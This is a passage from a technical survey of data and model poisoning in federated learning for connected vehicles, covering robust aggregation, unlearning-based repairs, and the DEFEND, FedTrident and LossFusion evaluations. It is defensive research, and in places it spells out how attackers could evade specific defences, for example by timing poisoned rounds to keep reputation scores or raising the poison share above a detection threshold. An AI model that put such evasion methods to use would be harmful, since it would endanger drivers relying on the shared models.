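The time two cars stay in range also limits how much they can exchange. Suppose their radios have a range of 300 metres and send 10 megabits per second. If the cars pass in opposite directions, each at 90 km/h, they have 12 seconds, enough to send 15 megabytes, or 7.5 per cent of a 200-megabyte model. If they travel the same way and their speeds differ by 7 km/h, they have about five minutes, enough for nearly two whole models. Demir and colleagues' classifier has only about 7,000 parameters and would take a few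 hundredths of a second to send, so their results are weak evidence about camera models.

*Operating Regimes of Decentralized Learning Under Mobility and Bandwidth Constraints* (2026) simulates these limits, including congested radio links and transfers that break off partway through a model. It finds three regimes, depending on contact times and link speed. Incomplete transfers probably also weaken clipping. If a car chose its clipping radius based on distances between whole models, an attacker who sends only the output layer can put the entire allowed change into that layer.

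Exchanging models with several neighbours also transfers more data than reporting to a server. A car with five neighbours receives a gigabyte per round instead of 200 megabytes. Broadcasting would let each car send its model only once and make it harder for a malicious car to send different models to different neighbours.

### Proofs for fixed and for changing networks

The guarantees of He et al., Gaucher et al. and Ballotta et al. all assume that the links stay the same throughout training. He et al. name changing networks as a useful future extension. Their proof doesn't directly carry over to such networks, because it requires the honest cars to be connected in every round. If car A meets car B every morning and B meets car C every evening, the three are never all connected at once, so γ is 0 in every round.

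Without attackers, plain averaging with suitable weights brings the cars' models into agreement on a changing network, as long as each day's links, taken together, connect all the cars. With attackers, the existing results for changing networks are weaker. Ballotta and colleagues cite one that replaces the average with a median on randomly changing networks, but it requires dense connections and concerns agreement on a value, not training. *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) cites an older analysis of a method that penalises differences between neighbours' models without forcing them to be equal. That analysis covers both fixed and changing networks. According to He and colleagues, the basic method of this kind has a worse guarantee than training alone. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic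 Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (August 2026) also addresses networks that change while attackers are present.

| Method | No anomaly labels | No trusted data | Raw data stay on board | No full retraining | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-centred clipping | yes | yes | yes | yes | fixed networks |
| Opinion dynamics | yes | each car trusts its own | yes | yes | fixed networks, bounded false messages |
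| Peer reputation with coalition test | yes | each car trusts its own | yes | yes | none |
| k-means filter with earlier labels | no | no | yes | yes | none |
| k-means filter without them | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Filter on position features | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |

The experiments leave the same gap. The two vehicle studies use links that change as cars move, but their defences inspect a car's own data and do nothing about a neighbour that sends a false model. The tests of clipping, stubbornness and reputation cover such neighbours, but mostly on handwritten digits and on links that don't follow moving cars. A carmaker could test both conditions together with fairly little effort by running self-centred clipping on recorded vehicle contacts, with some cars sending false models.

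## Repairing a poisoned model without retraining from the start

Excluding a poisoned car stops further harm, but its earlier updates remain in the model. If the server takes five rounds to recognise the car, it has already merged five poisoned updates, and each later round builds on them. Unlearning methods try to remove their influence without full retraining. Researchers developed many of these methods for privacy laws that can require a company to delete a person's data, and later tried them on poisoned data.

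### Going back to an earlier model

The simplest repair is rollback, in which the server restores a copy of the model saved before the attack. Copies take little space. A model with 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each occupies 40 megabytes, so saving a copy from each of 1,000 rounds takes 40 gigabytes.

Choosing which saved copy to restore is difficult because the round in which the attack began is unknown, as Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover*. The server can identify the round in which each flagged car first took part, and any copy from before that round is free of the car's influence. But if the car joined at the start, going back that far amounts to full retraining. Even a car that joined late may have been active for a long time. If it took 500 rounds to send five updates, as in the earlier example, the fleet loses everything it learned from honest cars in those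 rounds, including any changes to speed limits.

### Why subtraction fails

The server could instead store every update and later remove the poisoned car's. A model with one parameter, w, shows why this goes wrong. Four honest cars have data for which the best value of w is 1, and each sends the gradient w − 1. A poisoned car has data for which the best value is −4, and it sends w + 4. The mean of the five gradients is w, so if w starts at 0, it stays there. In every round, each honest car then sends −1 and the poisoned car sends 4.

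With a step size of 0.5, subtracting the poisoned car's share of ten rounds gives w = 4. Replaying only the honest cars' stored gradients gives w = 5 after ten rounds and w = 50 after a hundred. The honest cars sent a gradient of −1 every round because the poisoned car kept w at 0. Without that car, their gradients would have shrunk to zero as w approached 1. When Cao and colleagues replayed stored gradients this way on real models, the results were almost as bad as random guessing.

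### Estimating what honest cars would have sent

*Federated Unlearning* (2020) introduced FedEraser, which also rebuilds the model from stored updates but corrects them. The remaining participants train briefly on the rebuilt model, and the server combines the direction of each new update with the length of the stored one. The paper reports an expected fourfold speed-up over retraining.

In FedRecover, the server estimates most of the corrections itself. Let w̄(t) be the original model in round t, ŵ(t) the rebuilt one, and ḡᵢ(t) the gradient that participant i originally sent.

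1. The server removes the flagged participants and goes back to the starting model.
2. In the first 20 rounds, the remaining participants compute their gradients as usual. The server compares these with the stored ones to learn how each participant's gradient changes when the model changes.
3. In most later rounds, it estimates each gradient as

 ĝᵢ(t) = ḡᵢ(t) + Ĥᵢ (ŵ(t) − w̄(t))

 where Ĥᵢ is a curvature matrix that the server approximates with L-BFGS, as in FLDetector. It merges the estimates with the original aggregation rule.
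4. Every tenth round, all remaining participants compute their true gradients again, which also refreshes Ĥᵢ.
5. If any number in an estimate is abnormally large, the server asks that participant for the true gradient.
6. The last five rounds use true gradients only.

In the one-parameter example, an honest gradient rises by 1 when w rises by 1, so Ĥ is 1. The stored gradient is −1 and the original model was at 0, so the estimate is −1 + ŵ, which is exactly what the car would have sent. The rebuilt parameter reaches 0.999 after ten rounds. In a neural network, the curvature changes with the parameters, so the estimate is only approximate. Each participant also needs a separate Ĥ. When Cao and colleagues used one matrix for everyone, as FLDetector does, the recovered model could perform close to random guessing.

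With these settings, a participant has to compute 222 of 2,000 rounds, plus any that step 5 adds, so the largest possible saving is 88.9 per cent, and the measured savings come close to this. In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time, although the server used the trimmed mean. After recovery, the attack success rate was 1 per cent and the test error 7 per cent, the same as after full retraining. Participants saved 88 per cent of the work on average. In some tests, the saving shrank when the participants' data differed more, because more estimates were abnormal.

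Cao and colleagues also bound the distance between the recovered model and the one that retraining would give. If the server finds all the bad participants and uses the plain mean, this distance eventually falls to at most

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

where η is the step size, μ the curvature and M the largest error in any estimate. For small steps this is about 2M/μ. The proof requires an error function with a single valley, so for neural networks the experiments are the only evidence.

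The method also suits those experiments better than it would suit a fleet of cars. In the experiments, each participant sent one gradient per round, computed from a fixed dataset. A car using federated averaging takes many training steps before it sends an update, and it may no longer have the images it used for earlier updates. In that case, the formula would combine curvature from one dataset with gradients from another.

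### The storage bill

FedRecover needs every participant's update from every round. With the 10-million-parameter model, 100 vehicles and 1,000 rounds, that comes to

40 MB × 100 × 1,000 = 4,000,000 MB = 4 TB

The 200-megabyte model from earlier sections would need 20 terabytes. Storage depends on the number of cars per round rather than the size of the fleet, so a fleet of 10,000 from which the server selects 100 each time also needs 4 terabytes. In a larger example from Cao and colleagues, a million participants each join 100 rounds to train a small image classifier, and the server stores about 100 terabytes. A carmaker could afford the storage in any of these cases.

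In return, the cars save bandwidth. If a car receives a 40-megabyte model and returns an update of the same size in each round, it transfers 80 gigabytes over 1,000 rounds, but only about 10 over FedRecover's 122. Retraining with longer local training is an alternative if bandwidth is the only concern. In one comparison, it needed 35 per cent less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times the computation.

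The archive is a privacy risk, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who breaks into the server after training would find the whole history. Ordinary secure aggregation would prevent this, but it would also make the repair impossible. Cars that exchange models directly have no common archive, so each would have to store its neighbours' models. Even then, a poisoned car's influence may have arrived through several other cars.

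### Reversing, dampening and carrying on

Other repairs start from the poisoned model and need no archive. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), a different paper from the one on FedEraser, the participant to be removed reverses its own training. It changes the model to maximize the error on its own data, while staying within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other participants' models. The others then train for a few more rounds. This could work for a car that has filmed a doctored sign, because its software still follows instructions, but a Byzantine car could not be relied on to follow them.

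Pruning removes the parameters that the poison uses. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is a gentler version that shrinks them. For each parameter j it compares Uⱼ, the average squared gradient on the data to be forgotten, with Iⱼ, the same average over all training data:

if Uⱼ > αIⱼ, then θⱼ → θⱼ · min(1, λIⱼ / Uⱼ)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, the method shrinks a parameter to a fiftieth of its value if it is 50 times as sensitive to the poisoned data as to the data in general. Cars could compute these averages on board, so their images would not have to leave the car. But if the flagged car has unpoisoned data from snowy conditions, the method weakens the parameters that matter most for snow.

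The server can also fine-tune the model on its own clean examples. In Cao and colleagues' tests on MNIST, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the examples were distributed differently from the participants' data. It also requires trusted data, which the server is assumed not to have.

The easiest option is to exclude the flagged cars and keep training with the rest, in the hope that clean updates will gradually undo the poisoning.

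### How much of the poison remains

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. The models were GPT-2, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. All training data were in one place.

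One attack aimed to lower overall accuracy. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten more passes through the data, for three different counts of poisoned images out of 50,000.

| | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
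| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers trained afresh | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retraining reached 89.2 per cent. SCRUB trains a copy of the old model to match it on clean data and differ from it on poisoned data. Gradient ascent reverses the training on the poisoned images without the distance limit described above, and here it made the model unusable.

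Continuing to train the model did best. With 1,250 poisoned images, it recovered 17.1 of the 19.6 points lost, or about seven eighths. SCRUB recovered about three quarters, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that it completely failed against this attack. Retraining may still have been the better choice, since the paper's table appears to give its accuracy after the same ten passes. If so, retraining beat every repair method with the same amount of training.

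Continued training typically failed against more narrowly targeted poison. One attack altered images slightly to make the model misclassify a single chosen picture, and another made GPT-2 misjudge reviews containing the word "Disney". No method reduced the attacks' success to the level seen in a retrained model without a serious loss of accuracy. Gradient ascent removed some of the poison from the image classifier, but accuracy fell by more than ten points.

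The fourth kind of poison was harmless and served as a measuring device. The researchers added random noise ξ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed how the model's error on each clean original changes with its pixels, which gives a gradient g, and then

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε ‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has retained nothing of the noise, I follows a bell curve around zero. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of fresh noise, the test recognised 2.8 per cent of the training noise before unlearning. Perfect unlearning would bring this down to 1 per cent. Continued training left it at 2.8, and continued training with noise added to each step reduced it to 1.5. A more common test, which checks whether the model's error on the removed examples is suspiciously low, had suggested that most of the methods worked.

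A carmaker could use the same method by adding recorded noise to images in a few test cars and checking whether a repair removes the noise's trace. The check takes about a minute or less for models of this size. Failure would be a clear warning, although a repair could pass and still leave a real backdoor in place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so a tenth of the original computation may not be enough to move it back. They also move it in directions in which clean data hardly move it at all. A model with a backdoor already classifies ordinary images correctly, so honest cars send almost no gradient that would change its response to the trigger. The experiments behind both explanations used simple linear models, but the second explanation gives a carmaker good reason to doubt that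 further training on honest cars' data will remove a backdoor.

### Later tests

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in earlier studies by others, SSD partly or largely removed backdoors with simple triggers, such as a pattern added to the image. SSD failed in their own tests, and they attribute the difference to stronger attacks. Both results can be right, since a backdoor triggered by a visible pattern probably depends on a few parameters that SSD can find, while the effect of carefully optimised noise may be spread over many.

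*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 and 5,000 flipped labels, again with the poison already identified. ℓ₁-sparsity best balanced accuracy and forgetting. It continues training with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which pushes many of them towards zero, much as pruning does. Another method maintained accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. The results for backdoors differed from those for flipped labels, which supports Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that success against one kind of poison does little to predict success against another.

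A repair may not last, either. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers forget certain examples, and accuracy on those examples fell to about 50 per cent. It rose back to nearly 100 per cent when they fine-tuned the models on only the remaining data. A fleet's model also keeps training after every repair. If poison behaves like the ordinary examples in this study, a check on the day of the repair would miss its return.

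### When the server finds only some of the poison

Every targeted repair starts with a list of what to remove. Without anomaly labels, that list has to come from one of the detectors described earlier, so it contains the detector's errors. The table shows what each repair needs and which of the other three conditions it meets.

| Repair | What someone must identify | No trusted data | Raw data stay on board | No full retraining |
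|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | a round before the attack | yes | yes | only if the attack began late |
| FedEraser | bad participants | yes | yes | yes |
| FedRecover | bad participants | yes | yes | yes, cars repeat about a ninth of the rounds |
| Reversal by the removed car | bad participants | yes | yes | yes |
| Carrying on without flagged cars | bad participants | yes | yes | yes |
| SSD | bad examples or participants | yes | if cars compute the averages | yes |
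| Fine-tuning at the server | nothing | no | if the server collects its own set | yes |

Cao and colleagues varied the share of malicious participants that the detector missed. FedRecover's error stayed close to that of retraining, except with the plain mean when the detector missed 40 per cent or more. But the retrained model used for comparison had also learned from the missed participants' updates, so matching it does not mean that the poison has gone. How much harm the missed participants can do depends partly on the aggregation rule. If 20 of 100 cars are bad and the detector finds ten, bad cars make up 11 per cent of those that remain. A trimmed mean may well withstand that share, though a plain mean may not. In a test with the trimmed mean, the backdoor's success rate stayed low even though the missed attackers enlarged their updates to make up for those removed.

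Even full retraining can fail to remove a backdoor, because the poisoned examples nobody has found put the trigger back into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). An incomplete list of poisoned examples may therefore be more useful for changing the model directly than for retraining it. If all the poisoned images share a trigger, they probably rely on the same parameters, and a few of the images may be enough to locate them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied repair with an incomplete list in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, and SSD was partly successful. Schoepf and Foster's improved version of SSD reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. A server can't apply these to images it never receives, so each car would have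 to score its own.

False alarms do more harm in a repair than in a filter. When a filter wrongly flags a car that drives in snow, the model loses that car's next update, whereas FedRecover also removes everything the model has already learned from the car. In the earlier fleet of 100, where the filter flagged four of the ten cars with unusual data, a repair would remove all past contributions from those four. Cao and colleagues found that wrongly flagging up to half of the honest participants left FedRecover about as accurate as retraining without them. But they measured average error, which would barely change if the model got worse only in rare conditions.

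Attackers can also exploit the repair. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds two sets of examples, one harmful and one that cancels the harm. The model behaves normally until the attacker has the second set removed, and then it misclassifies an image the attacker chose. In a fleet, an attacker might put the two sets in different cars and make the cars with the cancelling set look suspicious, so that the server's repair sets off the attack. *Hard to Forget* concerns an attack that increases the computation needed for unlearning. As *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains, the attacker chooses poisoned data whose removal causes such large approximation errors that the system has to retrain from scratch. FedRecover could have a similar weakness, because each abnormal estimate makes a car compute its true gradient. Cao and colleagues leave attacks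 designed for the whole cycle of training, detection and recovery to future work.

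## Tests on vehicles that learn through a server

Researchers have tried most of the defences described so far on handwritten digits, small photographs or tables of numbers. A few have used vehicle data, with simulated cars that judge the road surface, predict the path ahead or recognise false messages. In the road-surface tests, the server filters updates, keeps a record of each car and repairs the model afterwards. Other studies examine these three defences separately.

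### Recognising a slippery road

A car that detects standing water ahead can slow down before reaching it. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, showed that flipped labels can make a shared model classify slippery roads as safe. They proposed a defence called FLARE, unrelated to the data filter of the same name. In December 2025, their paper *DEFEND* introduced a stronger successor.

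The tests of DEFEND used photographs from a public collection of a million road images taken by car-mounted cameras. Thirty of the 100 simulated cars were poisoned. The server picked 20 cars at random in each of 60 rounds.

| Task | Training images | Classes | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 58,800 | six, from dry to ice | water to dry |
| Material | 57,000 | asphalt, concrete, mud, gravel | gravel to asphalt |
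| Unevenness | 57,542 | smooth, slightly uneven, severely uneven | severely uneven to smooth |

Each car held just under 600 images on average, and the mix of classes differed between cars. Liu and Papadimitratos trained three small networks on each of three tasks, and the next table gives averages over all nine combinations. Source recall is the share of images from the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly.

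| Defence | Source recall | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 77.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% |
| Plain mean | 39.6% | 37.5% | 71.6% |
| Krum | 35.3% | 34.6% | 64.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 39.9% | 34.4% | 64.8% |
| Median | 48.1% | 28.2% | 72.6% |
| FLAME (clustering, clipping and added noise) | 42.4% | 30.1% | 58.9% |
| FoolsGold | 51.8% | 21.7% | 75.7% |
| FLARE | 59.2% | 18.9% | 75.9% |
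| DEFEND | 79.8% | 5.2% | 76.9% |

Krum and the trimmed mean protected the attacked class hardly better than the plain mean and lowered overall accuracy by about seven points. This fits Peng and colleagues' argument that robust rules can do more harm than good when labels are wrong and honest participants' data differ. The older methods also produced a dangerous model, and even with FLARE the model misclassified almost a fifth of the attacked images as the safer class.

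In its abstract, DEFEND claims an improvement of "at least 15.78%" over seven other methods, one of which is the undefended mean. In the body of the paper, this figure is the average reduction in attack success compared with the best other method in each combination. But the published results give an average reduction of 11.3 percentage points, which is still large, and a minimum of 7.0 points.

The claim that DEFEND performs as well under attack as an unattacked model holds only for the attacked class. Its overall accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average. In one combination (material, with a small transformer network), DEFEND's overall accuracy was 65.6 per cent, compared with 80.3 without an attack and 72.8 under attack with no defence.

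### How DEFEND filters and excludes cars

In each round, the server goes through these steps.

1. For every class, it measures how much each car has changed the output-layer parameters for that class, and adds up the lengths of these changes over all cars. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
2. It takes each car's changes for these two classes and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the cars as two overlapping bell-shaped clusters.
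3. It drops the denser cluster and averages the other cars' models.
4. It measures the merged model's source recall and attack success for the suspected pair. If either has become much worse, it discards the whole round.
5. It updates a rating for every car that took part, and permanently excludes any car whose rating reaches zero.

The first three steps closely resemble LFighter. They use only the output layer, which limits the defence to flipped labels. A Byzantine car could send honest-looking values for the output layer and put its changes in the layers below, which the server doesn't check. Attackers could also split into two groups, one relabelling water as dry and the other ice as wet. That would affect four classes, but the server examines only two.

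Ratings start at 0.8 and can't go above 1. A car gains 0.05 when it passes the filter and loses 0.20 when it is flagged:

rᵢ(t) = min(rᵢ(t−1) + 0.05, 1) if car i passed, and max(rᵢ(t−1) − 0.20, 0) if it was flagged

Four flags in a row therefore exclude a new car. Over time, a car flagged in one round out of five keeps the same score, because one loss cancels four gains. An attacker who knows this could poison every fifth round and never be excluded.

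If 20 of 100 cars take part in each of 60 rounds, each car takes part 12 times on average. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the filter flags ordinary honest cars 10 per cent of the time, honest cars with snow data 40 per cent and poisoned cars 60 per cent, and that the flags are independent. Once each car has taken part 12 times, the server will have excluded 0.1 per cent of the ordinary cars, 37 per cent of the snow cars and 86 per cent of the poisoned ones. As with the three-flag rule, the honest cars excluded are mostly those with unusual data.

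Cars sign in under pseudonyms, using short-lived certificates, but the server can still link one car's contributions within a training task. It can't link them between tasks, so a car's rating doesn't carry over to the next task unless the issuing authority revokes the car's certificates.

### Adding a repair

*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, March 2026) extends DEFEND. It changes how the server finds the attacked classes, how it lowers ratings and what it does after excluding a car.

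DEFEND finds the attacked classes by the size of the changes alone, which can mislead the server if many cars have just learned something new about snow. FedTrident also considers whether the cars agree. For each class l, it computes

disagreement I = 1 − (average cosine between each car's change and the mean change)

score S = (total length of the changes) × (1 + I)

If the changes for snow have a total length of 12 and a disagreement of 0.1, the score is 13.2. If those for water have a total length of 10 but a disagreement of 0.6, because cars push in opposite directions, the score is 16. DEFEND would rank snow as more suspicious than water, while FedTrident ranks water first. However, if the changes cancel out almost exactly, the server sets the disagreement to zero, even though opposing groups of cars could be the cause.

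The penalty now grows with each consecutive flag, from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.45, so three in a row are enough to exclude a new car. A single flag lowers the rating less than before, however, and an attacker could poison every fourth round and keep its rating.

When the server excludes a car, it subtracts that car's past contributions from the model:

w → w − (1/M) × (sum of the car's updates that the server had merged)

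M is the average number of cars whose updates the server merged in those rounds. The server needs to store only one running sum per car. For a 43-megabyte model and 100 cars, these sums take up 4.3 gigabytes, compared with about 51 gigabytes for all 1,200 individual updates. Liu and Papadimitratos chose this approximation to save storage, and they acknowledge that it ignores how the removed updates influenced later rounds.

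In the earlier one-parameter example, where the right value of w was 1, subtracting the poisoned car's share of ten rounds moved w from 0 to 4. FedTrident reduces this overshoot in two ways. First, it has usually filtered out some of the car's updates, so there is less to subtract. If only two rounds' updates had got past the filter, subtracting them would have moved w to 0.8. Second, the remaining cars keep training afterwards. Even from 4, five more rounds with only the honest cars would bring w back to 1.09.

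Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident on the same three tasks with six networks instead of three. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations.

| | Source recall | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 76.3% | 5.2% | 80.3% |
| Plain mean | 33.4% | 40.9% | 70.7% |
| DEFEND | 71.6% | 8.1% | 76.8% |
| FedTrident | 81.1% | 3.4% | 79.1% |

With the three additional networks, DEFEND no longer matched the attack-free model even on the attacked class.

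The researchers switched off parts of FedTrident to see what each contributes. With three of the networks, adding exclusion to the filter raised source recall by 11.3 points on average and lowered attack success by 4.6. Adding the repair raised recall by another 4.8 points and lowered attack success by another 2.7. The version without the repair also kept training after excluding cars, so the repair's subtraction seems to add something that further training alone did not.

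Some of that gain may be overcorrection. In the friction task with one network, source recall was 72.3 per cent without an attack, 75.0 with the filter and exclusion, and 88.0 with the repair. The poisoned updates had trained the model to classify water as dry, so subtracting too much of them would make it more likely than a clean model to predict water. This is the safer mistake for a driver, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But if the attacker had flipped dry to water, the same overcorrection would make the model more likely to classify water as dry.

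A harder test combined all three road properties into 27 classes, such as "wet mud". The attacker relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. FedTrident kept source recall at 74.4 per cent and attack success at 0.6 per cent, almost the same as without an attack (75.3 and 0.3 per cent).

In another test, the attackers changed their aim during training. In the friction task they relabelled water as wet for ten rounds, a subtle error, and then as dry for the other 50. FedTrident limited attack success to 2.9 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for DEFEND. But these attackers didn't adapt to the filter or the ratings.

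Small differences between the methods may be due to chance. For the transformer network on the friction task, the paper reports attack success with no attackers as 3.4 per cent in the main results and 8.2 per cent in the test that varies the number of attackers. If the two tests used the same settings, separate runs can differ by almost five points, about as much as DEFEND and FedTrident differ on average.

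Liu and Papadimitratos also report a version of accuracy that counts dangerous errors more heavily. They number the friction classes from 1 (dry) to 6 (ice) and give a wrong answer the weight

(e/2)^|i − j|

where i is the true class, j the predicted one and e is about 2.718. Mistaking a wet road for a dry one has a weight of 1.4, and mistaking ice for dry has a weight of 4.6. This is better than treating all errors alike, but the formula gives the same weight to a dry road mistaken for ice, which would only slow the car down. A carmaker would want a measure that distinguishes the two.

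### Where the thresholds come from

Neither system needs anybody to mark poisoned images. The clustering separates the two groups using the updates themselves, as FLANDRE does with distances, so the operator doesn't choose a cut-off. But the rewards, penalties and starting ratings are fixed, and Liu and Papadimitratos state that they chose DEFEND's settings empirically. An experimenter can tune such settings in a simulation because they know which cars are poisoned, but a fleet operator would have to reuse the same numbers without knowing whether they fit.

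The check on the merged model is a bigger problem because it needs trusted data. Measuring source recall requires correctly labelled images of water, and neither paper explains where the server would get them. FedTrident's description calls the check optional and says the filter remains effective without it, but the DEFEND paper partly credits the check for the results with half of the cars poisoned.

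The published check also has two errors. It discards a round if the change in source recall is below a threshold of 0.1. As written, this would reject every round in which recall doesn't rise by at least ten percentage points, so the intended threshold is presumably −0.1. The server also saves a rejected model's scores as the standard for the next round. If recall falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the server rejects the model but saves 60 per cent as the standard, so a model with 55 per cent would pass in the next round. Keeping the last accepted model's scores instead would prevent this.

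### Predicting a car's path

In many driving tasks, the model predicts a number, such as a speed or a distance. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) studied a model that uses a camera image to predict 17 points along the path the car will take. They used about 80,000 images from Zenseact's open dataset, recorded in 14 European countries.

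This task needs no human labels because the correct answer is the path the car drove, which its positioning system recorded. Because cars have limited storage, each of the 40 simulated vehicles received 60 new images in every round and discarded the old ones. Four vehicles were malicious, and the server chose ten of the 40 in each of 30 rounds.

Their attack FLStealth is a Byzantine attack. The attacker first trains an honest model h on its own data. It then trains a second model b that makes the error as large as possible while staying close to the first:

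minimise −κ · (error of b) + (mean squared difference between b and h)

With a small κ, the harmful model remains very similar to an honest one. The table shows the test error averaged over the last ten rounds and over ten runs.

| Defence | No attack | Flipped labels | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 7.92 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
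| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| PCA defence (outliers among compressed updates) | 3.26 | 3.40 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 484 |
| Loss-based rejection | 3.06 | 3.06 | 42.5 |
| Loss defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

Errors this large are possible because there is no limit to how far a predicted position can be from the true one, whereas a classifier can do no worse than get every image wrong. They also make the averages hard to interpret, since a single failed run could account for most of an average in the millions. The number of failed runs would have been more informative.

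Part of the failure may come from the random choice of vehicles. The trimmed mean removed two vehicles at each end, but the server sometimes picked three or four attackers. The probability of picking that many is 4.2 per cent in any one round, and 72 per cent for at least once in 30 rounds. Krum's guarantee did not apply either, because with f = 4 it requires more than ten participants.

Loss-based rejection failed because it can miss attackers whose updates offset each other. Like error-rate rejection, it tests the removal of one vehicle at a time, and here it dropped four per round. Suppose eight honest vehicles send 0 for a parameter, and two attackers send +10 and −8. The mean is 0.2, which does little harm. Without the first attacker it would be −0.89, and without the second 1.11, so removing either one appears to make the model worse. The server therefore keeps both attackers and removes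 four honest vehicles, which raises the mean to 0.33. Garg and colleagues found that this happened rarely but did great damage.

The loss defence measures the error of each vehicle's model on examples held by the server and removes the four models with the highest error. It stopped FLStealth, which is designed to increase that error, but did nothing against an attack that shuffles parts of a model without noticeably changing its error. LossFusion runs both loss-based defences and keeps whichever merged model has the lower error on the server's examples. It came within 0.1 of the attack-free result against every attack of this general kind.

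LossFusion needs trusted data, but these are easier to collect for this task than usual. A carmaker's own test cars could record correct paths without anyone labelling images. The recordings would still have to cover the roads and weather that customers drive in.

The second attack was a backdoor. The attackers added a small red square to 30 per cent of their images and bent the end of the recorded path to the right, so that the model would learn to turn when it saw the square. Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the defences effectively countered it. With the square present, the average error rose by 0.06 to 0.39, depending on the defence.

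These increases are small compared with a normal error of about 3 because the attack changed only the last five of the 17 points, while the error is averaged over all of them. With Multi-Krum the error rose by only 0.06, but the predicted paths still turned when the red square appeared. The study also includes no comparison with a clean model, which might make slightly larger errors on images with a red square too. A more useful measure would be the share of images in which the predicted path leaves the lane.

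In a demonstration with photographs from Singapore, a person beside the road held up a computer screen showing the square. The model, trained with LossFusion, then predicted a path to the right, although the road required one to the left. This shows that a trigger can work without being edited into the image, but a single pair of photographs is not enough to estimate how often it would.

The steering test by Raynal and Troncoso and the speed prediction by Badu-Marfo and colleagues are also regression tasks, but neither shows whether LossFusion's good results would hold elsewhere. The steering test had no server, and the speed prediction study rated its detection tests without giving error rates.

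### Recognising false messages

Cars broadcast their position, speed and acceleration to one another, and a false message could make another car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. The clean-label attack by Sagduyu and colleagues weakens a model meant to detect such messages. In their study, cars average models with the vehicles they can reach instead of using a server, but the defence works inside each car before training, so it would work with or without a server.

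The attacker ranks the message features by their influence on the model's output. It overwrites the most influential features in a tenth of the benign messages with values above the 99th percentile for malicious messages. The more vehicles the attacker controlled, the more often the model accepted malicious messages with these values, while its accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed.

The defence gives every message labelled benign five scores:

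- how much closer it is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one
- how many of its features have extreme values typical of malicious messages
- the model's error if the label "benign" is correct
- the share of malicious messages among its 11 nearest neighbours
- the number of almost identical messages

The car adds them with weights of 1.75, 1.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 and measures how many standard deviations the total lies above the average. It treats messages at 2.25 or more as suspicious, relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious, up to a limit, and may delete others. Relabelling helps here because the model then learns the opposite of what the attacker wanted. With this defence, attack success stayed low however many vehicles were compromised, and clean accuracy did not fall.

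The threshold has a surprising weakness. If a share ε of the messages all have the same high score, their distance above the average can be at most

√((1 − ε) / ε) standard deviations

If 10 per cent of the messages are poisoned, as in the test, identical poisoned messages can score at most 3 standard deviations above the average, which exceeds the threshold of 2.25. At 20 per cent they can reach only 2, so the car would detect none of them. An attacker could therefore escape detection by poisoning more than about 16.5 per cent of the messages, because the poison raises both the average and the standard deviation that the car uses to test each message. Comparing each score with the median would avoid this as long as most messages are clean.

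The defence also relies on correct labels for the malicious messages, and a car that has received none can't compute several of the scores.

Sagduyu and colleagues then treat attack and defence as a game. An attack succeeds with probability r_A if the defence is off and r_D if it is on. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. If attacking pays only while the defence is off, and the defence costs less than it saves, neither side has a single best choice. In equilibrium they act with the probabilities

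attack: c_D / (r_A − r_D)

defend: (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

For example, with r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.1, c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.07, the attacker attacks 10 per cent of the time and the defender defends 71 per cent of the time. Halving the cost of defence would halve the frequency of attacks without changing the frequency of defence.

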